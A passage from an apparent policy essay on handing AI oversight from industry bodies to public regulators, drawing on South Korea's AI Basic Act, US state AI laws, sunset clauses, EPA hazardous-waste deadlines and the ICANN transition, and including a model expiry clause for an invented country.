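South Korea did the opposite by giving a ministry broad powers at the start, then telling it not to use most of them yet. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the act covers high-impact uses of AI, the safety of high-performance systems and the labeling of generative AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT can inspect companies and order them to correct violations. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists ignoring such an order and refusing an inspection among the grounds for a fine.

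Two months before the law took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* a grace period of at least a year for fines. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry has also generally put off investigations, except after serious harm such as a death or a human-rights violation. Meanwhile, companies that are unsure of their duties can ask a help desk that the ministry runs through the software industry's trade association.

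The ministry's reason is that companies need time to learn the rules, and there is evidence that they do. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reported in September that the help desk had received 461 online inquiries, 212 of them about transparency duties. Eight months after the law took effect, and despite detailed guidelines, companies still weren't sure how to label AI-generated content or whether their systems counted as high-impact.

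Critics think the delay was the purpose. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The delay in investigations supports this criticism more than the delay in fines does, because inspections without penalties would still teach the ministry how companies work and teach companies what inspectors expect. Without inspections, the ministry may reach the end of the grace period knowing little more than what it has learned through the help desk.

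The grace period was due to end in January 2027. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' group, had asked for an extension. The federation argued that fining companies before the detailed criteria were settled would cause confusion, and smaller companies and startups also said they were not ready. The government had yet to decide. Officials had said in January that they might extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions, but neither is a test that a company or a court could check.

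### Which powers have moved

The table gives the position on 8 December 2026, with later dates already fixed in law.

| | Writing standards | Testing and inspecting | Punishing | Stopping a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Shared: public appointees led the drafting of the code, and companies set their own risk limits | Companies test; the Commission can evaluate models since 2 August 2026 | With the Commission since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can restrict or recall a model since 2 August 2026; no approval needed before release |
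| California | Companies | Companies | With the attorney general since 1 January 2026 | Companies |
| New York | Companies; the new office can add reporting rules from 1 January 2027 | Companies | With the attorney general from 1 January 2027 | Companies |
| Illinois | Companies | Companies, with private audits from 1 January 2028 | With the attorney general from 1 January 2027 | Companies |
| South Korea | The ministry, through a decree and guidelines | The ministry, but mostly on hold until January 2027 | The ministry, but on hold until January 2027 | The ministry can order a company to suspend a violation; no approval needed before release |

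The power to punish has moved furthest, usually by taking effect automatically on a set date. The Commission's powers began that way, and the duties in New York and Illinois will too unless legislators change the law first. South Korea's date is less firm because the grace period is ministry policy, which the ministry can extend without a legislative vote. But if the ministry does nothing, the grace period ends and fines become possible, so it is up to companies to ask for an extension.

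The power to write standards has moved least, and nearly every further step depends on a further decision. A standards body has to finish a European standard and the AI Office has to accept it. New York's new office has to decide to write rules. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but only the legislature can act on the advice. Illinois's agency will make similar recommendations from 2029. None of the three state laws has a later stage in which a public authority decides how safe a model has to be.

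A legislature can set a date for fines to begin because a court can apply them to whatever safety framework a company has written. Setting a date for a safety standard is harder when nobody knows how to write the standard yet. But legislators could set a deadline for a decision, for example by requiring New York's office to publish by 2029 either a minimum standard for frameworks or its reasons for not having one. Until some authority has such a duty, companies will still decide what their frameworks require, even though an attorney general can punish them for breaking those frameworks.

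## Whether sunset clauses end interim arrangements

A deadline for New York's new office would achieve little if missing it had no consequences. A sunset clause adds the threat of expiry, which supporters think forces legislators to decide about arrangements they would otherwise leave alone. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that legislators who face a newly recognized risk should usually prefer a temporary statute, since they can decide again once they know more.

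In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Other critics expect renewal to become routine, or fear that a regulator's powers will expire while the industry body carries on.

### What a clause has to settle

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. Its process, as Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process* describes it, answers the five questions that anyone drafting such a clause has to settle:

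- What expires? A regulatory agency or board, or one of its functions.
- When? On a date in the statute. Across the states, the usual interval is four to twelve years.
- Who reviews it? A state office, which recommends before the date whether to keep, change or end it.
- Who must act to renew it? The legislature, by passing a bill.
- What is the fallback rule? The agency gets one year to wind up its work.

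The legislators who created this process were worried about too much regulation, and their statute, which FindLaw reproduces, includes a finding that regulatory agencies "tend to become unnecessarily restrictive". If legislators miss the sunset date, the public loses a regulator. A clause meant to end industry oversight must instead make the industry body's authority expire.

### A bargain in which only the fallback changes

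In the invented country from the first section, Parliament has until 31 December 2029 to decide what follows the Model Testing Council's certificates. Suppose two groups of members can each block a bill. One group considers only the companies' interests and the other only the public's. They have three bills to choose from, with these yearly gains and losses compared with the present:

| Bill | Companies | Public |
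| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew the Council's recognition | No change | No change |
| The AI Safety Authority writes the tests and the Council runs them | Lose $20 million | Gains $30 million |
| The Authority does all the testing | Lose $50 million | Gains $60 million |

A bill passes only if both groups prefer it to the fallback.

| Fallback if no bill passes | Companies | Public | Bills that could pass |
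| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Council's certificates stay valid | No change | No change | None that changes anything |
| Nobody can certify a model, so releases stop | Lose $200 million | Loses $40 million | Any of the three |
| The Authority takes over with the staff it has, and tests slowly | Lose $80 million | Gains $35 million | Only the full handover |

Under the first fallback, the companies' allies can block both reforms and keep the Council. The second looks much tougher but is less reliable, because the public's allies also want to avoid a halt. Late in December they may well accept a renewal, which is the shortest bill to write. The third works best because the public's allies find it acceptable, so they can refuse the two weaker bills. The companies' allies then prefer a properly organized handover to a slow one.

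Now suppose Parliament has already given all the testing to the Authority, but the Authority's powers expire in 2029 and the Council takes over unless Parliament renews them. The companies would gain $50 million from a lapse, so their allies block the renewal, even though the public would lose $60 million.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewals in Congress and reaches a similar conclusion. Renewal depends on whether a few key legislators find the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one expired acceptable.

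Two federal laws fit this pattern. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many new semi-automatic rifles for ten years. President George W. Bush said he would sign an extension, and in March 2004 the Senate added one to another bill, but that bill failed. The House never voted on an extension, so the ban ended that September without its opponents having to win a vote.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much the nuclear industry had to pay after an accident. Congress set it to expire after ten years, partly because insurers had no experience with reactors. Without a renewal, new reactors would have lost the protection, which neither the industry nor most of Congress wanted. Congress has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until the end of 2065. Legislators can therefore keep renewing a benefit for an industry if they also dislike what would happen when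 it expired.

### How often expiry dates end anything

Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted sunset laws since 1976, surveyed all 35 states that had such laws. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reports that these states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies. They closed almost one in five, changed about one in three, and kept fewer than half with little or no change.

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) found a similar share in a later sample. Eleven states carried out 505 reviews between 2005 and 2014 and ended 104 boards or laws (21%). Ohio accounts for 79 of these, because it reviews an unusually large number of small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states the share was about 11%, and Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended none of the 48 they reviewed.

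So renewal is usual but not automatic. Neither study can show how many of the closed bodies would have survived without a deadline. A board's work may continue after it closes. Maryland ended its State Board of Electrologists, which licensed people who remove hair with an electric current, and gave that work to a new committee under the State Board of Nursing. Anyone drafting a handover clause for AI would want a similar result, in which the separate body closes and a permanent authority takes over its work.

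The 1982 survey found several problems with the reviews themselves. In 70% of the states, the average public hearing drew 25 people or fewer. A third of the officials who replied said they heard only from licensed professionals, and pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected the reviewers' advice. In seven states, the agency under review played a major role in preparing its own evaluation. Almost half the states lacked good measures of how well an agency was doing. A review of an AI industry body would probably have all these problems, since the companies would have the most to say and would hold most of the data.

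Israel's experience is more encouraging. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found that temporary laws grew from 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset, Israel's parliament, to 15.41% in the nineteenth, and that most of those studied had expired. But temporary laws often deal with passing problems, so there is little reason to renew them. An industry testing body is more like a licensing board. Its employees and paying members may want to keep it, as a board's staff and license holders may want to keep the board.

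### The hazardous waste hammers

A legislature can also use a deadline to make a regulator finish its work. In 1984 Congress, frustrated by how slowly the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was regulating hazardous waste, gave the agency between 24 and 66 months, depending on the waste, to set standards for treating waste before companies disposed of it on land. Congress added "hammers", strict rules that would take effect automatically if the agency missed a deadline.

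Congress used a "soft hammer" for two batches of waste, for which EPA's standards were due in 1988 and 1989. If EPA was late, companies could keep using landfills that met certain technical requirements, as long as they certified that they had no practical way to treat the waste. After 8 May 1990, a "hard hammer" would ban land disposal of any waste on the original list unless EPA had set a standard for it.

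This gave companies that might otherwise have lobbied for delay a reason to want the rules finished, because delay would have led to a ban, which was usually worse for them than having to treat their waste. EPA did not finish the whole first batch on time and let the soft hammer apply to some of it, but it met the final deadline. EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* lists a press release, dated 8 May 1990, announcing that the restrictions were complete.

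The same law gave EPA six months to set standards for any waste it listed as hazardous after 1984, but imposed no automatic ban if the agency was late. According to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, the agency missed these deadlines and the Environmental Defense Fund sued. EPA then agreed to a schedule and issued the outstanding rules in four stages between 1991 and 1998.

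The comparison isn't perfect, because six months was a much tighter deadline and EPA gave the hammers priority when assigning staff. But the same agency was writing the same kind of standard under the same statute. It finished on the day of the deadline when missing it would have triggered a ban, but ran years late when the consequence was a lawsuit. This is better evidence for a strict fallback than the state reviews are for expiry dates in general.

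The hammers also caused problems. *Waste-law amendments are taxing EPA's resources* (1985) described an agency already strained by its many deadlines a year after the law passed. A court later found that part of the rule EPA finished in May 1990 did not address other toxic ingredients that some wastes might contain, and EPA had to revise it. Congress also had to do much of the regulator's work in advance. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* calls many of the provisions nearly indistinguishable from the regulations EPA had to write under them.

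A hammer for AI would be harder to design. Congress could ban untreated waste from landfills because companies had other ways to handle much of it, such as burning it or treating it chemically. A ban on releasing untested models would leave a company no alternative, so legislators would face great pressure to lift it. A milder penalty that legislators would allow to take effect might work better.

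### What expires in AI laws and bills

Legislators have already put expiry dates into several AI laws and bills, and the dates apply to very different things.

| Law or bill | What ends | When | If legislators do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | The state's AI office and its program of agreements with companies | 1 July 2027 | The state loses its AI staff, and companies lose the program |
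| Colorado's act of 2026 | Companies' chance to fix a violation before the state sues | 1 January 2030 | Enforcement gets stricter |
| Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026 | A ban on state laws that regulate AI development | After three years | States can regulate again |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of 2025 | The Energy Department's testing program | Seven years after it becomes law | Federal testing under the program ends |
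| SANDBOX Act, a Senate bill of 2025 | A company's waiver from federal rules | After two years, renewable up to ten | The rules apply to the company again |

The sunset clause in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would end the testing programme itself, which is a poor design for anyone who wants a lasting public tester. A company that disliked the tests would only need to prevent a renewal vote in the seventh year. The SANDBOX Act is better because it puts the time limit on companies' exemptions, but a company could renew its waiver four times and stay exempt for ten years, longer than several generations of models.

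Utah has already extended its AI act once. The act was originally due to end on 7 May 2025, about a year after it took effect, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the date to July 2027 and changed nothing else. A separate 2026 bill to revise the office's duties does not change that date. Utah Code's *Legislative Oversight and Sunset Act* lists repeal dates that require a committee review, but the AI act is in a different chapter.

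The office studies AI and makes agreements that can reduce a company's fines or give it time to correct a violation while it tries out a product. Another extension seems likely because both the state and the companies would lose something if the act lapsed, so an extension would be little evidence of whether the office has done well.

Colorado's expiry date is better. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers companies that use automated tools in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. If the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, the company gets sixty days' notice to do so before the state sues. The act repeals this provision at the start of 2030, so companies that want to keep it will have to persuade the legislature to act. The same subsection requires the attorney general to report annually on how often companies received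 this chance. That requirement will also end, after only two reports, which may weaken the debate over renewal.

Proposed time limits on overriding state AI laws have become shorter. In May 2025 House Republicans proposed stopping states from enforcing AI laws for ten years (Gross, *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years*). Senators considered a five-year version, but on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the ban, blames drafting flaws and procedural problems for the defeat.

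The June 2026 draft would preempt only laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and would do so for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would also require transparency and outside audits, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* presents as part of a political trade for preemption.

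A three-year limit is much better than a permanent override, because states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. But by then a state might have lost the staff who knew how to use them, and Congress could add an extension to an unrelated bill. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that the June draft itself included such an extension, which would have kept a temporary 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information in force through fiscal 2035.

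### Colorado's postponed AI Act

Colorado's earlier AI law shows the limits of a good fallback rule. In 2024 the state required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, starting on 1 February 2026. The duties would begin unless legislators acted, so opponents needed new legislation, which they obtained twice.

| Date | What happened | Start date afterwards |
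| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | The governor signed a law postponing the act | 30 June 2026 |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement | 30 June 2026, without enforcement |
| 14 May 2026 | The governor signed a law replacing the act | 1 January 2027, with narrower duties |

Companies never had to comply with the original act. The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but companies must still keep records and tell people when they use these tools. Some of the changes may be improvements, since a narrower law can be easier to enforce. But the handover itself went backwards, because each delay left companies in charge of their own systems for longer and the duties that finally remained were weaker. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules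 likewise took new legislation. A fallback rule keeps a date in place if legislators do nothing, but a majority can still vote to change it.

Even January 2027 is uncertain. According to LawFuel, the block on enforcement also covers the new act and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on whether to grant xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a longer one. xAI has 28 days to request the longer block after the state attorney general finishes the detailed rules. If the rules are finished on 1 January 2027, xAI can wait until 29 January to file, and if the judge then rules against it on 1 April, enforcement can start on 15 April. Any delay by the attorney general pushes back every later step, which benefits the companies.

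The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new act's first budget year, assuming it would need the equivalent of two-fifths of an extra full-time employee. That isn't much for writing the rules on time, let alone enforcing them.

### A clause to end interim industry oversight

The following clause would apply to the Council and the Authority in the invented country. It sets an expiry date for the industry body, transfers money and staff early, as Britain's handover did, and includes a mild hammer provision.

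> 1. Until 31 December 2029, a company may release a frontier model if it holds a certificate from the Council or the Authority. From 1 January 2030, only the Authority's certificate counts.
> 2. From 1 January 2028, companies must pay the Authority the fees they now pay the Council. The Authority may hire the Council's staff, and must pay for the testing that the Council still does.
> 3. By 30 June 2028, the Council must give the Authority all its tests and results, with the right to use and change them.
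> 4. By 31 December 2028, the Auditor General must report to Parliament on whether the Authority can do the work. The report does not change the date in clause 1.
> 5. From 1 January 2030, if the Authority has not decided on a model within sixty days of receiving it, the company may release the model. Until the Authority decides, the company must pay for any damage the model causes, even if the company was not careless.
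> 6. Parliament may postpone the date in clause 1 only once, by no more than twelve months, in an act that deals with nothing else.

Clause 5, the fallback rule, should work like the third rule in the bargaining example. Because releases continue, Parliament has less reason to panic and renew the Council's recognition. Companies would still prefer a certificate to unlimited liability, so they would want the Authority to be fast and well staffed.

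Liability, however, is a poor safeguard against the worst dangers. No company could pay for a pandemic, and investigators might never trace one to a particular model. Parliament might therefore make an exception for models that fail a quick screening for biological weapons, keeping them off the market until the Authority decides. That would bring back some of the pressure for a renewal, but for far fewer models.

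Clause 2 could weaken testing in 2028 and 2029, because the Council's best people may leave while its certificates still count. If they join the Authority, it could lend them back to the Council. Britain's FSA similarly did the self-regulators' work before it had their powers. Companies might also rush models through the Council's tests in December 2029. Parliament could discourage this by making every Council certificate expire six months later, though the Authority would then have a backlog to test in its first half-year.

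Clause 6 is the easiest to defeat, since a later Parliament can repeal it with an ordinary vote. Under it, supporters of a delay would still have to ask for one openly instead of adding it to a budget. If the Council's staff had moved by then, postponing the date would achieve less, because the Authority's employees would be running the tests anyway.

The clause also leaves the Authority free to keep the Council's tests for years, as the American audit board did with the profession's standards. Parliament could give each borrowed test an expiry date, for example the end of 2031. Parliament would then need another fallback rule for any test the Authority had not replaced, and the simplest would require the Authority to publish its reasons for keeping that test.

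## How a two-year transition at ICANN took eighteen years

In June 1998 the US government announced that it would hand control of the internet's naming system to a private body by 30 September 2000 at the latest. It set no rule for what would happen if it missed that date, and it kept control until 1 October 2016. Legislators are considering a transfer in the opposite direction for AI oversight, so this case is useful evidence about how interim arrangements last, but not about how a regulator takes over.

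### Why control of the root matters

When someone types www.senate.gov, their computer needs the numerical address of the machine that holds the site. *Internet Management* (Guerrero, 2002), testimony for the congressional watchdog GAO, describes the lookup. The computer queries a root server, which directs it to the .gov server. That server directs it to the senate.gov server, which supplies the address. The root servers all copy one master list, the root zone file, which covers every "top-level domain", such as .com or .jp (Japan). Whoever approves changes to this list decides which top-level domains exist and who runs them. A government with that power could in theory delete another country's domain, and most websites and email addresses under it would soon stop working. No law makes anyone use the list, but a computer that follows a different one risks losing contact with the rest of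 the internet.

### From Jon Postel's list to ICANN

Jon Postel, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, began keeping track of the internet's names and addresses as a graduate student, under contracts with the Defense Department. People came to call this work the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), though it was never a formal organization. The IANA functions consisted of handing out blocks of numerical addresses, maintaining the contents of the root, and assigning the technical codes that internet software shares.

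Domain names became valuable in the 1990s. Network Solutions registered those ending in .com under a government agreement, charged $50 a year, and had no competitors. Nobody had settled who controlled the root. In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of the other root servers to copy the master list from IANA's computer instead of the one at Network Solutions, and eight of the twelve did. Postel called it a test and reversed it after the White House objected.

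That June the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published its plan, *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), usually called the White Paper. It argued that a private nonprofit would be more flexible than government and could represent users around the world. A January draft had committed the government to phasing out its role "in no event later than September 30, 2000". The final version kept this as an "outside" date, but only if the new body was "established and operationally stable" by then. The White Paper had no legal force, and nobody had yet signed an agreement.

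In October Postel proposed the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, and died two weeks later. GAO's *Department of Commerce* (2000) reports that, according to ICANN, Postel had been mainly responsible for choosing its interim board. The Commerce Department received four rival proposals, allowed ten days for comments, and signed an agreement with ICANN on 25 November 1998.

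### What would have happened on 1 October 2000

Under the agreement, published by ICANN (1998), the two sides would design and test procedures for running the naming system, and Commerce would hand over management once the tests succeeded. The agreement was due to end on 30 September 2000, but the two sides could amend it at any time. Commerce would keep its oversight until they made further agreements.

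The expiry date applied only to the joint project. If the agreement had lapsed, Network Solutions would still have run the master root server under a separate agreement that gave Commerce the final say. ICANN therefore had a strong reason to ask for more time, and Commerce had little reason to finish the transition. In July 2000, twelve weeks before the deadline, GAO reported that Commerce had no plans to transfer the root server system and had not examined whether it legally could.

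The two sides extended the agreement five times, always in September. The dates come from NTIA's *DOC/ICANN Agreements* and the amendments themselves.

| Extension | New end date | What Commerce asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2000 | 30 September 2001 | Completion of the remaining tasks |
| September 2001 | 30 September 2002 | Completion of the remaining tasks |
| September 2002 | 30 September 2003 | Revised tasks and quarterly reports |
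| September 2003 | 30 September 2006 | Milestones, many with dates |
| September 2006 | 30 September 2009 | Annual reports and a midterm review |

### Why the date kept slipping

The Commerce Department decided whether ICANN was ready for the transition, and approving it meant giving up power. Guerrero found that the department supervised ICANN mainly through informal conversations, without formal records. By mid-2002 it had given ICANN only one written assessment, three years earlier. Officials explained that they had held back because other countries might think the United States was directing ICANN. That worry was reasonable, but because the department said so little publicly, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the delay was ICANN's fault.

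ICANN also could not complete some of the tasks alone, because they required contracts with the root server operators, the regional bodies that hand out numerical addresses, and the managers of about 240 country domains. By May 2002 it had signed with two of the country managers and nobody from the other groups. Many of them had done the work for years without a contract and could carry on without one, so they had no reason to hurry.

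In 2000, Commerce and ICANN agreed to remove from the list the tasks for electing directors to represent ordinary users, although no election had yet taken place. About 34,000 people voted that October and filled five seats, but ICANN later abolished the elections.

Distrust of ICANN made delay easier to defend. In February 2002 its own president, Stuart Lynn, told the board that ICANN could not succeed without fundamental reform and that a purely private model had proved unworkable. Members of an ICANN forum voted 148 to 54 for opening ICANN's role to competing bids, according to InternetNews' *Critics Charge ICANN Experiment Has Failed*. The Department of Commerce acknowledged complaints that ICANN was arbitrary, secretive and too ready to interfere in companies' prices in its *Statement Regarding Extension of Memorandum of Understanding with ICANN* (2002). It extended the agreement anyway,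 partly because "no obvious alternative exists".

Commerce was probably right not to hand over the root in 2000 or 2002. ICANN had brought in competition, which cut the price of a domain name from $50 a year to about $10, but it still had no working independent review for people who thought it had broken its own rules. But Commerce had not prepared anyone else to take over, and it spent just under $250,000 on its dealings with ICANN in the first year and a half. If a government's only candidate is not ready and it does nothing to develop another, it will probably face the same choice a year later.

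Foreign governments disliked one country having this power, and some wanted a United Nations agency to take it over. Their pressure made American control harder to justify, but it also gave American officials a reason to keep control, because they feared that governments that censor the internet might gain influence over the root.

In June 2005 the United States stopped presenting its control as temporary. NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005) said the government would "maintain its historic role in authorizing changes" to the root zone file. It gave no end date and did not mention ICANN's readiness. InternetNews' *U.S. To Keep Control of Internet DNS* pointed out that this went against earlier pledges. From then on, ICANN could have completed every task in the agreement without gaining control of the root. The government could reverse its policy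 on its own because no statute had required the handover.

The 2006 extension (Department of Commerce, 2006) was looser than the one before it. ICANN would report each year on its progress against its own bylaws, its plans and a list of responsibilities its board had adopted. Most participants in the midterm review thought ICANN still had important work to do (NTIA, 2008), but the review did not cover the separate contract under which ICANN performed the IANA functions.

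The agreement finally ended on schedule on 30 September 2009. ICANN's *Affirmation of Commitments* (2009) replaced it and provided for panels drawn from internet users and companies around the world to review ICANN's performance. APC, a network of civil society groups, welcomed this but noted that the United States still had influence through the IANA contract, its contract with VeriSign (which had bought Network Solutions) and California law. The government no longer supervised the project, but Commerce still had to approve every change to the root.

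### The 2014 announcement and the last two years

On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role and asked ICANN to bring together internet users, companies and engineers to write a plan. The plan had to have broad backing, keep the system secure and open, meet the needs of IANA's customers, and support joint management by these groups. NTIA would not accept a replacement led by governments. The IANA contract was due to expire on 30 September 2015.

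NTIA's stated reasons were that ICANN had matured and that international support for this kind of management was growing. Both were true, but neither explains the timing, which was more likely due to Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance, which began in June 2013. That October, the heads of ICANN and other internet bodies called for faster internationalization of the IANA functions. Keeping control had become more damaging to the United States because it strengthened the governments that wanted the United Nations to take over.

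The American contract had also been a check on ICANN. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance quoted in CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014), warned that ICANN wanted autonomy, like all organizations, and that others would have to "keep it in check". The groups writing the plan used the time before the transfer to get new powers over ICANN:

- Groups representing its users can act together to reject its budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove directors.
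- Anyone harmed by a breach of the bylaws can take ICANN to an independent panel, whose decision is binding.
- A separate affiliate performs the IANA functions, so the users can move the work elsewhere if ICANN does it badly.

ICANN's board resisted an earlier version that would have given outsiders more power. It accepted these limits largely because Commerce would not give up its oversight role without them. In 1998 ICANN had promised to help develop a neutral review of its decisions, but it had no comparable deadline for doing so.

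Congress, meanwhile, tried to slow the process. In December 2014 it barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role before the end of September 2015, and a year later it renewed the ban until 30 September 2016. The plan was not ready in 2015 in any case, so Commerce extended the IANA contract to the same date. Commerce accepted the finished plan in June 2016. Senator Ted Cruz pushed for another ban that September, but Congress passed its spending bill without one.

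On 28 September, Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued to stop the transfer. They argued, among other things, that the government was giving away public property without Congress's consent. GAO had raised the property question in 2000 without answering it, but earlier that September it concluded that the root zone file was unlikely to be government property. A federal judge in Texas refused to intervene on 30 September, and the contract expired at midnight.

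If nobody had acted in 2000, the government would have kept control, but in 2016 its control ended automatically when the contract expired, and opponents had a few days to win a new statute or a court order. The expiry date alone did not guarantee the transfer, because Commerce could have extended the contract again, as it had a year earlier. It let the contract lapse because the administration wanted the transfer. Donald Trump, whose campaign opposed the transfer, won the presidency less than six weeks later, so the United States might still control the root if Commerce had extended the contract for another year.

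### European law changes ICANN's rules

Under the White Paper's plan, anyone on the internet would be able to look up who had registered a domain name and how to contact them, mainly so that trademark owners could find people misusing their brands. ICANN required the companies that sell domain names to publish this information in databases known as WHOIS. The Department of Commerce encouraged this, and its 2003 *Statement Regarding Extension of MOU with ICANN* included milestones for making the data more accurate.

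In May 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. A week earlier, ICANN had adopted a temporary rule that let companies hide most personal details from the public. ICANN also sued a German company for refusing to collect some of the contact details its contract with ICANN required, but the court in Bonn sided with the company. The temporary rule could last no more than a year, and ICANN then replaced it with an "interim" policy that kept much the same requirements. The permanent policy did not take full effect until August 2025.

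NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, added duties in the other direction. Companies that register domain names must keep accurate data, check it, and answer legitimate requests for it within 72 hours. Together, the two laws moved important decisions about registration data to European legislators, though no European authority gained formal power over ICANN.

The White Paper had anticipated this, saying that placing the new body in the United States would not displace other countries' laws. The European Commission's *Internet Governance, Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998) soon added that the body would have to notify the Commission under European competition rules. An AI industry body would be in a similar position, since a privacy or product safety regulator could make it illegal for members to follow one of the body's rules. Regulators can constrain the body this way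 only on subjects that existing laws cover. European privacy law changed what ICANN could publish about people, but not who controlled the root.

### Two arrangements, four signs

The US role and ICANN's role were entrenched in different ways.

| Sign of entrenchment | The US government's role until 2016 | ICANN's role since 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The promised date passes without a transfer | Yes, repeatedly | Does not apply: nobody has promised a further handover |
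| The incumbent keeps the final say | Yes: Commerce approved every change to the root | Mostly: its users can block some decisions, and its rules must comply with local law |
| The successor lacks staff, access or money | Partly: ICANN did the daily work but did not control the root | Yes: no public authority is ready to do the work |
| The law requires or presumes the arrangement | No, except for Congress's temporary spending bans | No statute requires it, but its contracts bind companies across the industry |

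The US role lasted so long without a statute, which suggests that an arrangement can become entrenched just because the party in charge never has to give it up. The lack of a statute also made the role easy to end once the administration wanted to. If Congress had written Commerce's approval of root changes into permanent law, letting a contract expire would not have been enough to end it.

### Which lessons apply to AI

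ICANN's history is another reason to attach an expiry date to the power itself. If CAISI and an AI industry body signed a two-year agreement to prepare for public testing, its expiry would not change who certifies models.

The body that stands to lose power should not judge whether its successor is ready. Google's plan for AI, in which the industry body validates its own standards, has a similar weakness. A transfer also should not depend on signatures from people who lose nothing by refusing. If a public tester could take over only after every frontier developer had signed an access agreement, one developer could delay the handover for years.

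Legislators should also settle the terms before they give an industry body what it wants. ICANN's users got binding review and the power to remove directors while ICANN was still waiting for its independence. An AI body that wants legal recognition might agree to share its tests and results with a public authority, and it would have much less reason to agree once it had been recognized.

Other parts of ICANN's history do not carry over to AI. Nearly everyone on the internet benefits from using the same root, so ICANN's basic technical rules are largely self-enforcing, whereas an AI company may gain from skipping a test that its rivals take. The delay in ICANN's transition did limited harm because the United States rarely interfered with the root and the internet kept working. Even a two-year delay could do much more harm in AI, since companies release new models every few months.

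The largest difference is that an AI regulator needs new legal powers and a staff of testers. A government can give up a power by letting a contract expire, but it takes a statute to let a regulator inspect and fine companies. Britain's financial regulator secured its staff by taking over the self-regulators' employees early. ICANN already had the people and the systems, and its staff kept doing the same jobs after the government contract expired on 30 September 2016.
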